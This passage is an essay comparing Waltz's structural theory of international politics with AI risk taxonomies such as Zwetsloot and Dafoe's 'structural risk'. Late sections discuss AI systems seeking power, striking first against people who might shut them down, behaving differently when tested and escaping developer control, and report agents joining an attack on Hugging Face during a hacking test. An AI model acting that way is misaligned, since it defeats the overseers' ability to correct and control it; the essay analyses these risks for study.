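His best evidence is an earlier depression, from 1873 to 1896, when huge increases in output made the prices of farm and factory goods plummet worldwide. In Britain, cheap foreign grain weakened the landed aristocracy and hastened the spread of democracy. In France and Germany, landowners and industrialists won high tariffs, which strengthened the French republic and steadied Bismarck's new empire. In the United States, angry farmers built the Populist movement, which lost partly because immigrants driven out of Europe by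 the same crisis voted with their Republican employers. The fall in prices changed politics in all four countries, but the effect depended on who already held power.

Gourevitch also draws on the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who studied how late industrialisers catch up. Britain industrialised first, when textile machines were small and cheap enough for private investors to pay for them. By the time Germany caught up, industry meant steelworks and chemical plants, and banks and the state had to organise the money. The sociologist Barrington Moore added that the old classes and institutions that helped Germany industrialise so quickly also made it more vulnerable to fascism. On this account, some of what looks purely German about 1933 stems from Germany industrialising late, which a historian could discover only by comparing it with other countries.

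This makes it harder to credit a result to the second image alone. If Nazi rule helped cause the Second World War, and conditions abroad helped produce Nazi rule, then the international system affected the outcome partly through the character of one state. But Gourevitch's evidence gives Waltz only limited support, because grain prices and the order of industrialisation, though facts about the whole system, are not the same as anarchy. A world government that allowed free trade would have faced them too. *The second image reversed* also covers writers who trace domestic institutions to military rivalry, whose arguments are closer to Waltz's concerns.

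### What a good sorting of causes must do

Anyone who sorts causes should first state what they are explaining and what they are comparing it with. "Why did war come in 1914?" might mean why it came in that particular year, why Austria's quarrel with Serbia drew in the other great powers, or why Europe had great-power wars at all. Anarchy is a permissive cause, so it mainly helps explain the last.

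They should also say what would have changed if the cause had been absent, and what they imagine in its place. Without Papen's intrigue, Hitler might not have become chancellor that January. But Germany had been governed largely by presidential decree since 1930, so it might well have ended up with some other authoritarian government. Papen's intrigue therefore does more to explain which dictatorship Germany got than why it got one. Likewise, the claim that anarchy causes war is incomplete until someone says what kind of government would replace it, since a weak world government might only turn wars between states into civil wars.

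A sorting that meets these demands will often place one event under several headings. Likewise, a single AI incident may involve misuse, an accident and a structural risk. The sorting also cannot settle by itself where to act, because the cause that made the most difference may be one that nobody on the spot could remove. In January 1933, for example, no one in Berlin could have ended the world slump, but Hindenburg could have refused to appoint Hitler.

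## What Waltz means by structure

Waltz's disagreement with Singer rested on the claim that the international system has effects of its own. To defend that claim, he had to define the system apart from the states in it. His definition of structure, in chapters 4 and 5 of *Theory of International Politics*, is so narrow that it leaves out most of what people mean by "the international situation".

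### Troublemakers and trouble

Waltz divides theories of international politics into reductionist and systemic ones. Reductionist theories explain what happens between states entirely by what people or states are like. Lenin's theory of imperialism is one of Waltz's examples, because it traces wars over colonies to capitalist economies' need to invest abroad. Systemic theories also look for causes in how the system is arranged.

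Waltz compares two sentences: "He is a troublemaker" and "He makes trouble." The first describes a man's character and the second describes an outcome. A troublemaker may fail to make trouble if the people around him are strong enough to stop him, just as a peacemaker may fail to make peace. The German socialists of 1914, for example, wanted peace but voted to fund a war. If outcomes depend on the actors' situation as well as their qualities, nobody can predict the outcomes from the qualities alone.

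Waltz still has to show that the situation matters much in international politics. Ruggie (1983) sets out Waltz's argument in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, a long review of his book. Similar outcomes keep recurring even though states change their form and aims, new weapons replace old ones, and alliances come and go. If the outcomes depended only on what states are like, they should vary as much as states do. Scholars who look only inside states tend to add another variable each time an outcome surprises them, and Waltz thought they would never be able to stop.

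This inference is reasonable but leaves room for doubt, partly because human nature, like anarchy, is common to all states. The outcomes also look more similar the more loosely we describe them. Renaissance Italy and the Cold War both had "balancing", but a historian would find many differences between them.

Waltz uses "structure" to mean a set of conditions under which agents gain from some conduct and lose from other conduct. The structure itself does not act; only states and other agents do. He does not mean a device that does a job inside a system, though people sometimes call such devices structures. The liver, for example, keeps a person's blood sugar within a certain range whatever he eats, and a progressive income tax narrows differences in income whatever people earn.

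*Systems, levels, and structural theory* (2019) argues that this does not make his theory systemic, though most scholars accept that it does. In the older understanding, a system is a whole that arises when particular kinds of parts come together in particular ways, so what a part is may depend on its place in the whole. Waltz instead treats a system as structure plus interacting units, so he can take states as given and ask how structure constrains them. This makes the theory simpler, but it becomes harder to ask whether the system helped create the states, as Gourevitch thought it did.

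### Ordering principle, functions and capabilities

Waltz describes any political structure by its ordering principle, the functions of its units and the distribution of capabilities among them. He starts with domestic politics, where the ordering principle is hierarchy because some offices have the right to command others. The units differ in function, since courts judge and legislatures make laws. They also differ in capabilities, which affects how officeholders behave. British prime ministers have usually spent many years in Parliament and depend on their party there, so they tend to move no faster than it will follow. American presidents may come from outside Congress and have to bargain with a body they don't control. Individuals differ a great deal, but the two offices produce habits that last for decades.

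The ordering principle between states is anarchy. Waltz compares an anarchic system with a market, which nobody has to design. Firms try to make money for themselves, and their separate decisions create a market that none of them may be able to control. For example, if every wheat farmer plants more to earn more, the price may fall so far that they all earn less. In the same way, states that pursue their own ends create a system of self-help, which then affects what each can achieve.

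Waltz leaves the functions of the units out of his definition of structure when the system is anarchic. Inside a country, a city can leave farming to the countryside because a government enforces contracts and keeps the roads open. A state that relies on another for its food or defence has no such protection. States therefore try to do much the same things for themselves, such as raising taxes, running courts and keeping armies, although some do them far better than others. Since states have roughly the same functions in every anarchic system, we can't use functions to tell one such system from another.

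Some states are exceptions, such as Iceland, which has no standing army and relies on its allies. Waltz's theory allows for such cases because he claims only that states face pressure to be alike, and because he judges a system by its great powers. But his argument for dropping functions from his definition of structure depends on the exceptions staying minor.

That leaves the distribution of capabilities, which in practice means the number of great powers. Waltz estimates a state's capabilities from its population, territory, resources, wealth, military strength, and political stability and competence. He argues that although capabilities are attributes of individual states, their distribution is a property of the whole system, so including it doesn't break his rule against counting states' attributes as structure. Someone who studied only Germany could measure its army, but couldn't find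 out whether Germany was one of two great powers or one of five.

Ruggie describes these components as layers. Anarchy is the deepest, and the distribution of capabilities can only strengthen or weaken its effects. Trade is one of Waltz's examples. Anarchy makes states wary of depending on each other, and he argues that they depend on each other even less when there are fewer great powers, because those powers are larger and large countries do more of their business at home. He concludes that economic interdependence was lower in the 1970s, when there were two great powers, than before the First World War, when there were several.

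Ruggie objected that Waltz measured interdependence by the trade of the great powers alone, so the great powers served as both the cause and the measure of the effect. Ruggie also thought that the number of powers could not explain how the two periods differed in kind. Before 1914 the leading governments mostly left markets alone, whereas after 1945 they opened their economies to trade but tried to protect their citizens from the harm it could do. The periods differed in what governments believed they owed their own people, which Waltz's definition of structure leaves out.

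### What the definition leaves out

Waltz's definition of structure excludes every attribute of states except their capabilities. It leaves out whether governments are democratic or authoritarian, who leads them, what they believe and what they want. It also excludes states' dealings with one another, including alliances, trade, international institutions and habits of cooperation. Technology counts only to the extent that it makes one state stronger than another.

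Waltz also leaves alliances out of structure, even though they look like part of how the system is arranged. Europe had two opposing blocs in 1914, but Waltz still counts it as multipolar because each bloc contained several great powers that decided for themselves whether to stay in. Italy, for example, was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary but entered the war on the other side in 1915. In a system with two great powers, either can lose an ally and there are still two great powers.

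Waltz leaves out so much partly to avoid circular explanations. If a scholar defines the structure of the Cold War as hostility between two blocs, he can't then use that structure to explain why the blocs were hostile. Waltz first establishes how states are placed so that he can then tell whether their placement affects what they do. His other reason is that a theory, as he wrote in his 1988 article, isolates one realm from all others in order to deal with it intellectually. He knew that economics, ideology and domestic politics affect relations between states, but he thought a theory that included all of them would be closer to a description.

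Jack Donnelly calls the philosophy behind this "maximum abstraction". Structural realists give up richness for a simple theory that holds across many times and places. Donnelly doubts that they gain as much as they think, because explanations that look structural usually also depend on what states want. For instance, Waltz's account of the balance of power requires only that the system be anarchic and that its members wish to survive, but the wish to survive is a preference. Waltz can answer that nearly all states have this preference, so it can't explain why one behaves differently from another. That answer works less well when a prediction depends on more than survival. A state that wants only to be safe may stop arming when its neighbours do, while one that wants their territory may see an opportunity. Waltz's definition doesn't distinguish between these states.

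### Patterns and single decisions

Waltz accepts that his theory isn't meant to explain foreign policy. In *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy*, Waltz (1996) argues that governments produce foreign policies, so a theory of foreign policy has to explain what governments do. He compares his own theory with the economic theory of markets, which can explain why competition pushes prices down but not why one firm cut its prices in March and another waited until June. In *Theory of International Politics*, he makes the same point about the theory of gravity, which nobody expects to explain the wandering path of a falling leaf.

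The alliance between France and Russia shows how much Waltz's theory covers. In 1890 the German government let a treaty with Russia lapse, and by 1894 Russia had an alliance with France. Russia was an autocracy and France a republic, and they had little in common except a powerful neighbour. The theory gives us a reason to expect that strong states will meet this kind of resistance, even from unlikely partners. It doesn't predict that Russia would be the partner, that the alliance would come in 1894, or that it would be strong enough to counter Germany. Ruggie stresses that the theory predicts balancing, meaning efforts to offset a rival's power, but not that these efforts will produce a balance.

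Jackson, in *Analyticism*, observes that almost all the debate over Waltz's book has involved trying to undo its deliberate spareness. Scholars have added leaders' perceptions, domestic politics and the incentives of particular states to the theory, hoping to make predictions that one government's behaviour could disprove. Jackson's point is a fair defence of Waltz. Because Waltz never offered such predictions, a single government that fails to balance does not refute him.

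The defence also limits the theory, because a theory of broad patterns can't show that any particular government had no choice. It is also hard to test unless someone specifies how often states would have to ignore the pressure before the pattern counted as broken. Waltz answered several critics in *Reflections on Theory of International Politics* (1986), and he held that structures "shape and shove" states without determining what they do. The definition of structure doesn't specify how strong that pressure is.

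### Nuclear weapons and the place of technology

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for this definition, because few things have done more to change how great powers treat each other. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz separates changes of the system, which only the end of anarchy would bring, from changes in it. He places big changes in transport, communication and war-fighting at the level of the units. He calls nuclear weapons the greatest such change in modern history, or perhaps in all of history, but they left anarchy in place.

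Waltz counts a fall in the number of great powers as a change in structure, because it changes the distribution of capabilities, but the system is still anarchic, so he doesn't count it as a change of system. A change in structure can therefore matter less than a change at the unit level. Waltz never ranks causes by their level, so he can say without contradiction that a weapon made more difference than a new great power would have.

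An article from E-International Relations accepts Waltz's account of the effects of nuclear weapons and argues that it exposes a flaw in his theory. If something that starts inside states can do so much to prevent war, structure explains less about war than the theory suggests. This limits what anyone can infer from Waltz's definition of structure, though it does not make the definition wrong. Two systems could have the same ordering principle and the same number of great powers and still differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

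The phrase "unit level" also fits nuclear weapons badly. A state can deter an attack if enough of its missiles would survive one, which depends on its rival's missiles as well as its own. Deterrence is therefore a relation between arsenals. Waltz included the distribution of capabilities in his definition because nobody can discover it by studying one state alone, and the same is true of the ability to strike back after an attack. He could reply that a theory has to leave some things out to stay simple. That is a good practical reason, but it means that he left technology out to keep the theory simple, not because technology has no effects across the system.

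By Waltz's definition, an AI system is no more part of the structure of international politics than a missile or a railway is. AI could change the structure indirectly, if it made another state a great power or put one state far ahead of all the others. It could also make anarchy more or less dangerous without changing the number of great powers, for instance by making surprise attacks easier to carry out or easier to detect. Someone who says that AI has changed "the structure" of world politics may mean either effect, but only the first is a structural change by Waltz's definition.

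### Ruggie and the medieval world

Ruggie thought Waltz's definition of structure was too thin because it could not describe the shift from medieval to modern Europe, the largest change in European politics in a thousand years. By Waltz's own account, medieval Europe was an anarchy, since neither the pope nor the emperor ruled over everyone else. Modern Europe is an anarchy too. If the functions of units drop out of the definition, the two can differ structurally only in their distribution of capabilities, and Ruggie considered it nonsensical to explain the shift that way.

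The Middle Ages were distinctive because rights of rule overlapped. Several people could hold title to the same land, and one ruler could be another's vassal in one region and his lord in a different one. Ruggie borrows an example from the historian Joseph Strayer, who imagined a king of France sending three letters on the same day. One went to the count of Flanders, an unruly vassal of the king. Another went to the count of Luxembourg, a prince of the Holy Roman Empire who drew a yearly pension from the French king. The third went to the king of Sicily, who ruled a sovereign state but was also a prince of the French royal house. It is hard to say which of these letters counted as foreign policy. As late as 1547, each of the four French secretaries of state looked after a quarter of France and the foreign lands next to it.

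Ruggie argues that Waltz misread the sociologists' term "differentiation". Waltz took it to mean how units differ from one another, found that states do much the same things, and dropped it from his definition of structure. Ruggie thinks it refers to the basis on which units are separate. Modern states, for example, are separated by their claims to exclusive authority inside their borders, much as a landowner claims the right to keep other people off his property. Understood this way, differentiation stays in the definition, and it can vary while anarchy continues.

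The change from overlapping rights to sovereignty affected how rulers behaved. Medieval rulers took account of each other's dignity and rank when they bargained, whereas modern governments look for a rough equality in what each side gives. The medieval evidence suggests that this roughly equal exchange follows from sovereignty, rather than from anarchy as Waltz thought. Rulers who claimed exclusive control of their territory also needed a way to talk to each other, so they allowed embassies under foreign authority on their own soil.

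Waltz could answer that his theory is about systems of states and need not explain how states arose. The medieval record also gives him some support, since papal claims to supremacy provoked the kind of resistance he would expect. But Ruggie's example shows that "anarchy" covers arrangements that differ in important ways, so we can't infer from the word alone how actors will treat each other.

Ruggie's other criticism is about where change comes from. He borrows the idea of dynamic density from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who used it to mean the quantity, speed and variety of dealings in a society. Rising density can put pressure on the rules about who owns or controls what. Ruggie finds support in work by the economic historians Douglass North and Robert Paul Thomas on Europe between 1300 and 1700. In their account, a growing population brought diminishing returns from land, migration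 widened markets, and it became worthwhile to provide justice and protection over larger areas. Rulers seeking revenue reorganised property rights and government, and in the Netherlands and Britain the changes made the economy grow.

Waltz treats dealings between states as affected by structure but not as affecting it. When he considers new technologies or shifts in population and industry, he tends to ask whether the United States and the Soviet Union are still ahead of everyone else. If they are, he concludes that the structure hasn't changed. Ruggie would also ask whether the changes had made it harder for two superpowers to keep the dangers of anarchy in check. He writes that Waltz's theory contains "a reproductive logic, but no transformational logic". A structure can change only through what its units do, so a theory that sets those activities aside can't be used to predict when the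 structure will change.

Later events support this criticism. In 1979 Waltz thought the system of two great powers was robust and that only a united Europe might end it in the foreseeable future. It ended in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up, largely for internal reasons. In Waltz's theory this counts as a fall in the number of great powers, but the theory gave little reason to expect it. Ruggie had not foreseen the collapse either. He said he was trying to show only that Waltz had built part of his expectation of continuity into his premises, not that the expectation was wrong.

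### Interaction capacity and structural modifiers

Other critics wanted to add technology without giving up Waltz's framework. *The Logic of Anarchy* (Buzan, Jones and Little, 1993) did this with interaction capacity, which is how easily actors can reach one another. It depends heavily on technology, and the railway to Seistan would have increased it. Anarchy has effects only between actors who can reach one another. In 1400, no authority stood above both the Aztecs and the kingdoms of Spain, but anarchy put no pressure on their relations because they could neither trade with nor attack each other. A century or so later, ships had made both possible.

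Buzan and his colleagues, like Ruggie, allow units to have different functions under anarchy. Smith (2019), in *Recollecting a lost dialogue*, thinks this would help realists make sense of the European Union. Its member states have handed trade negotiations to common institutions while keeping their own armies, which is hard to describe if every unit must have the same functions.

Glenn Snyder (1996), in *Process Variables in Neorealist Theory*, proposed a category of "structural modifiers" for influences that belong neither to structure nor to single states. He was responding to Joseph Nye, who had pointed out that Waltz's framework has no obvious place for incentives other than power, or for the ability of states to communicate and cooperate. Snyder classed both as modifiers, along with military technology, institutions and norms. A modifier changes the effects of the ordering principle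 and the number of great powers without changing either one. Nuclear weapons are much better described as a structural modifier than as "unit level".

Snyder treated alliances separately, as relationships, and described relationships as the conduit "through which structural effects are transmitted to behavior." The distribution of capabilities may give France and Russia a reason to work together, but once they sign a treaty, a quarrel involving one of them matters to the other in a way it didn't before.

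Scholars had already been using one modifier for years, the balance between attack and defence. Offence–defence theory, which builds on Jervis's point about weapons, is about how this balance affects the risk of war. Lynn-Jones, in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, describes it as a variation of structural realism and not strictly a theory of its own. Realists can use it to explain why the same anarchy is more dangerous in some periods than in others, but they have to judge which weapons favour attack and which favour defence, and generals have often judged this badly.

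Snyder's list is awkward for realists who want to add only weapons. If military technology belongs on it because it changes the effects of anarchy across the whole system, then institutions and norms belong whenever they do the same. Governments can also change some modifiers. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between Washington and Moscow, the two governments set up a direct teletype link. The system still had two superpowers and no authority above them, but each could now reach the other quickly in the next crisis.

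## How AI risk taxonomies sort causes, and what they owe to Waltz

Slow messages made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, although nobody misused the telegraph and it worked as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought AI could also cause harm without misuse or malfunction, and that most people who studied its dangers were missing this. By early 2019, people commonly divided the risks into misuse and accidents. Those who worried about misuse debated whether to review AI research before publication, while those who worried about accidents tried to build systems that were more robust and easier to interpret.

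Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both groups looked mainly at the last step before the harm, where a person misused the technology or a system behaved unexpectedly. Both groups also aimed their policies at that step, for instance through ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits. But the causes often go back much further, and governments could intervene at many earlier points. The article's example is the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables may have rushed governments into all-or-nothing mobilisation. Historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered, but if they did matter, the railways made war more likely without any misuse or malfunction.

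Someone who takes what the article calls a structural perspective would ask whether a new technology makes defensive moves look like attacks, spreads easily, adds to uncertainty, forces a choice between safety and performance, or makes a competition look winner-take-all.

### Two directions of influence

AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. The clearest worry in 2019 was about nuclear deterrence. AI might process sensor data well enough for one state to track another's submarines and mobile missiles. The other state would then fear losing its ability to retaliate, and in a crisis it might escalate first, even if it wanted only to defend itself. AI would have made the resulting war more likely, even if the war itself involved no AI.

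Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not know how plausible this was, and experts still disagree. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the political scientist James Fearon's view that states could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome. They add that a groundless fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to launch their own weapons. The 2019 article gives other examples. If AI helps hackers more than defenders, states will feel more pressure to break into each other's networks early. Outside security, AI could favour large companies until a few of them dominate a market, encourage employers to replace workers, or make it cheaper to collect and sell personal data.

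People's circumstances can also change what they do with AI. In March 2018 an Uber test car, with a safety driver at the wheel, killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

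The US National Transportation Safety Board finished its investigation nine months after the article appeared, and its findings complicate the case. The car's software repeatedly reclassified the woman, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The board named the safety driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight. So the vision system's defenders were only partly right, and the pressure on the engineers was one of several causes.

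### The one-agent test

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structure from agency by asking how much the risk would change if one agent behaved differently. If a would-be terrorist gives up his plan, or a careless engineer becomes careful, the risk of misuse or an accident may fall a great deal. They think such a change would barely affect the risk in many other situations. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

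The result of this test depends on the number of agents and on how the harm comes about. Suppose, with invented figures, that five companies can each build a dangerous system, each has an independent 80 per cent chance of releasing it too early, and one early release is enough for a disaster. The chance of disaster is then 99.97 per cent, and it falls only to 99.84 per cent if one company becomes perfectly careful. With two companies and a 20 per cent chance for each, the same change by one company lowers the chance of disaster from 36 per cent to 20 per cent. If each early release instead does its own share of the damage, one careful company out of five removes a fifth of the expected damage whatever the others do. A risk can therefore be more or less structural. These calculations leave out how the other companies respond to a company that slows down, which might reassure them or encourage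 them to hurry.

The Uber crash does not easily pass the test. If the engineers had left the emergency brake on, or the driver had watched the road, the woman might well have lived. The case looks more structural if we imagine replacing the engineers rather than reforming them, and ask whether other competent people under the same pressures would have made the same choice. Waltz thought about states this way, since he expected better leaders to face the same neighbours. Whether a risk counts as structural can therefore depend on whether we imagine reforming an agent or replacing it.

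How a cause is sorted also depends on who counts as an agent. In July 2026, AI agents run by the developer OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the next month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Stopping any one of the 700 would have made little difference. But OpenAI was also a single agent, and it could have prevented the attack by isolating the test properly. A government is a single agent in this sense too, so a legislature may be able to stop a race that no company in California can stop by itself.

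### The evidence for a debt to Waltz

The 2019 article never mentions Waltz. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say they chose the word "structural" because social scientists often contrast structure with agency. That contrast is much broader than Waltz's theory, and sociologists use it to discuss class, law, custom and much else.

The passage closest to Waltz is about regulation. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change incentives by making rules that everyone knows about, and the usual obstacle is that regulators lack money and skill. Countries face a further obstacle in regulating each other, because no legitimate authority above them can put the rules into effect. The article's example is autonomous weapons. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, knew that such weapons could go wrong, and he expected the United States to adopt them only if its adversaries did and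 gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed."

This is third-image reasoning, since it explains why the same safety problem is harder to solve between states than inside them. But Hobbes and Rousseau reasoned in much the same way long before Waltz, so the passage alone can't show where the idea came from.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe almost certainly knew Waltz's work. When their article appeared, Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Dafoe had studied the liberal peace and the role of reputation and honour in causing wars. Dafoe had also argued that military and economic competition constrain how technology and society develop, which is close to Waltz's view that competition limits what states can safely do.

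The article's details owe more to Jervis, however. Besides his point about attack and defence, he had argued that the security dilemma is worse when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Both ideas appear in the article, the first as a worry that AI will help attackers in cyberspace and the second as a question about whether a technology blurs the line between defensive and offensive actions. When Dafoe returned to the subject in 2020, he cited Jervis for the claim that technology can make war more tempting by shifting the balance between attack and defence.

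Waltz excluded that balance from structure, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the word for almost anything in a situation that affects people's incentives. Most of what they call structural in international politics, such as missiles that may not survive an attack, is what Snyder called a structural modifier. Their market examples fit Waltz's definition only by analogy. If AI reduced an industry from ten firms to two, the change in how capabilities are distributed among firms would resemble a fall in the number of great powers. The pressure on Uber's engineers fits even less well, because it came partly from a chief executive who could give them orders.

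Their structural causes also work differently from anarchy, which Waltz treated as only a permissive cause. The threat that a chief executive may close a unit gives its staff a reason to take risks now, so it pushes them towards harm as well as failing to stop them.

Someone could have reached much of the article's argument from engineering instead. Specialists in system safety look for the causes of disasters in budgets, deadlines and management as well as in broken parts. Commenting in 2023 on an AI researcher's post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), Scott Emmons asked where the term "structural" came from. He said the related literature he had seen, such as work on system safety, used "systemic". A reader referred him to the 2019 article. The "x-risk" in the post's title is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably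 permanent disaster.

Waltz therefore probably influenced the AI vocabulary indirectly. He did much to make structural explanation normal in the field where both men trained, but the AI vocabulary does not include his strict definition of structure.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not adopt Waltz's pessimism. They wanted social scientists and historians to join the debate, and they recommended building norms and institutions while the subject was still fairly calm. They thought this would require a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring those lines, and the political means to punish anyone who crossed them. They cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, as evidence that rivals can sometimes manage this. The record is mixed. The United States left the missile treaty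 in 2002, but the Montreal Protocol is still in force. In their view, leaders can cooperate once they see that a structural risk threatens all of them, whereas Waltz's theory leaves out leaders' perceptions.

### The three images beside the AI categories

However much or little AI risk taxonomies owe to Waltz, his images are a useful check on them. The images identify places where a cause might lie, so we can see which ones the taxonomies leave out.

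| Waltz's image | Nearest AI risk | What a remedy would change | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: human beings | A criminal misuses a system, or a careless engineer causes an accident | People's motives, training or access | Careful and well-meaning people can also cause accidents |
| Second: the internal order of states | A developer has a poor safety culture, or a state regulates badly | The company or the government | Misuse, accident and structure include no separate category for it |
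| Third: the system of states | Rivals press one another to move faster and take less care | Agreements, monitoring, or an authority above the rivals | Companies already have governments above them |
| None | A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend | How developers train and control the system | The system can act, but is neither a person nor a state |

Misuse matches Waltz's images least closely. A government that uses AI to track and arrest its opponents is misusing it by any ordinary definition, but the cause lies largely in the form of government, which belongs to the second image. If the government built the system because it feared a foreign rival, the third image also applies.

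A more serious weakness of the three-part AI scheme is that it has no separate category for organisations. Uber's poor safety culture was a problem with the company, not with one person or the whole industry. A company can change its own culture without waiting for its rivals, and people who classify such failures as "structural" may overlook that remedy.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors avoid this problem by tracing catastrophic AI risks to four sources: malicious use, organisational risks, AI races and rogue AIs. These correspond quite closely to the four rows of the table, although the scheme is meant to cover AI catastrophes, not the causes of war. Hendrycks and his co-authors stress that the sources interact. In one of their examples, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, someone steals or leaks its system, and a malicious person then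 uses it to do harm. The race, the company's decision and the attacker's motives all help cause a single event. They call their four sources "proximate causes", which fits the attacker better than the race, since the race had its effect two steps earlier.

The AI categories also differ from Waltz's images in that someone can call one AI risk structural without making any claim about the others, whereas the third image is about the main cause of war in general. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted the structural perspective to complement the accident and misuse perspectives.

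### When the AI system is an actor

Rendall and colleagues observe that the reasons people give for expecting advanced AI systems to seek power "resemble arguments in neorealist international relations theory." The best-known reason is that power, resources and survival help with almost any goal, so a system may seek them whatever its developers built it to do. Waltz reasoned similarly that states have many different aims but can achieve none of them unless they survive. Neither argument requires malice, and Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without hating ants.

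Another reason is that when states commission AI systems, their leaders are likely to want systems that serve their own interests rather than humanity's. States that don't give priority to power may lose influence to those that do, so the most powerful systems would tend to belong to the states that most want power. On this argument, a system could contribute to a catastrophe while doing exactly what its owners wanted.

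There could even be a security dilemma between people and an AI system. People might fear that the system was about to gain an advantage over them, and the system might anticipate that they would try to shut it down. Each could then have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate, just as a hunter may abandon the stag hunt because he expects the others to do so.

The comparison between AI systems and states has limits. An AI system in a company's data centre is not under anarchy, because its developers can retrain it, restrict its access or switch it off. Its situation would be like a state's only if it escaped their control, so the comparison can't show that any system will escape. Waltz also thought that states care more about keeping their position than about maximising their power, partly because a state that grows too strong provokes others to ally against it. An AI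 system far stronger than everyone else would have less reason for such restraint.

In his discussion of the first image, Waltz took human nature to be constant, but the goals of AI systems can differ from one system to the next, and developers influence them through training. For example, a system that only has to finish a short task might gain very little by acquiring resources. Waltz's objection to reforming human nature therefore does not apply to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

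The result of training is hard to check. As Rendall and colleagues point out, trainers can reward a system for what it does but mostly don't know why it does it, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training. Some systems can also tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. They quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

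Rendall and colleagues note that one state with a decisive lead in AI might replace the anarchy between states with a hierarchy, and that a superintelligent system beyond human control "might itself become the hierarch." By Waltz's definition, either outcome would be a change of system, which even nuclear weapons did not bring about.

### A perspective or a category

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argue that structure is primarily a perspective for examining any risk. They drew many of their points from a talk by Zwetsloot. On their account, the Uber crash can be partly an accident and still have structural causes. Likewise, researchers who want publications and a good reputation may release a language model that others use to spread misinformation, which involves both misuse and incentives. It therefore makes little sense to ask what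 share of AI risk is structural, and it is more useful to ask how much improving incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures.

They do describe two groups of risks that this perspective brings out, which follow the two directions in the 2019 article. The first is AI risks with structural causes. In some of their examples, competent people with no bad intentions hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind economically or militarily, until the systems control the future. The second is dangers that are not really about AI but AI makes worse, such as nuclear war after one state learns to find another's hidden launch sites. Both groups overlap with misuse and accidents, but each includes cases that are neither.

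Krueger criticized the division into accidents and misuse more sharply. He thought that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable and excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world. Almost nobody wants that, he argued, but many people will accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. He recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as an introduction, but also claimed that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. This claim doesn't fit well with the post, because giving structural risk a share of the total treats it as a category with boundaries, which Clarke and Whittlestone advise against.

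Several readers disagreed with Krueger about the terminology. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" can suggest that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think that developers only need to be more careful, when incentives push them towards less care. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, wanted to keep some way to distinguish a disaster that the people who switched on a system wanted from one they did not. He said newcomers often assume that warnings about AI must be about villains.

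Much of this disagreement comes from using the same words to explain harm and to assign blame. A developer who releases an unsafe system because a rival is about to do so acts under pressure but may still deserve blame. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post suggests borrowing the law's grades of fault: intent, a side effect the person knew about, recklessness, negligence and true accident. These grades describe blame better than "accident" and "misuse" do, but they barely cover incentives. Someone who wants to prevent similar harm would still have to examine the pressures on everyone involved.

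Clarke himself later had doubts about the vocabulary. In a comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, he wrote that it mostly adds confusing abstraction, and that the main point is simply that things can go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often because of all three. Labels that depend on which was "mostly" responsible seemed to him unclear and rather unnecessary. This simpler list makes it clearer what to look for, but it leaves out who could change the incentives, which is where two companies under one government differ most from two states.

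Other writers have kept the term and developed it. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, draws on complex systems research to add harmful feedback loops to the two directions of influence. A loop might begin when rivalry leads two states to put AI into their early-warning systems. Each then has less time to judge the other's moves, grows more suspicious, and automates further. Sorting each step as an effect of structure on AI or of AI on structure would miss how the steps reinforce one another.

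Some official schemes have also kept the category. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind, with Shah as lead author, divided the risks of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They defined structural risks by a version of the one-agent test: several people, organisations or AI systems interact to cause harm, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented it. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by experts with the backing of about thirty governments, uses "systemic risks" instead of structural ones. These include lost jobs, concentrated markets and damage to privacy. The report treats competition between developers mainly as something that makes all the risks harder to manage.

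The DeepMind researchers concentrated on misuse and misalignment. A single developer can do a good deal about both by changing how it trains its systems and who may use them. It can do much less on its own about structural risks, as the researchers define them.

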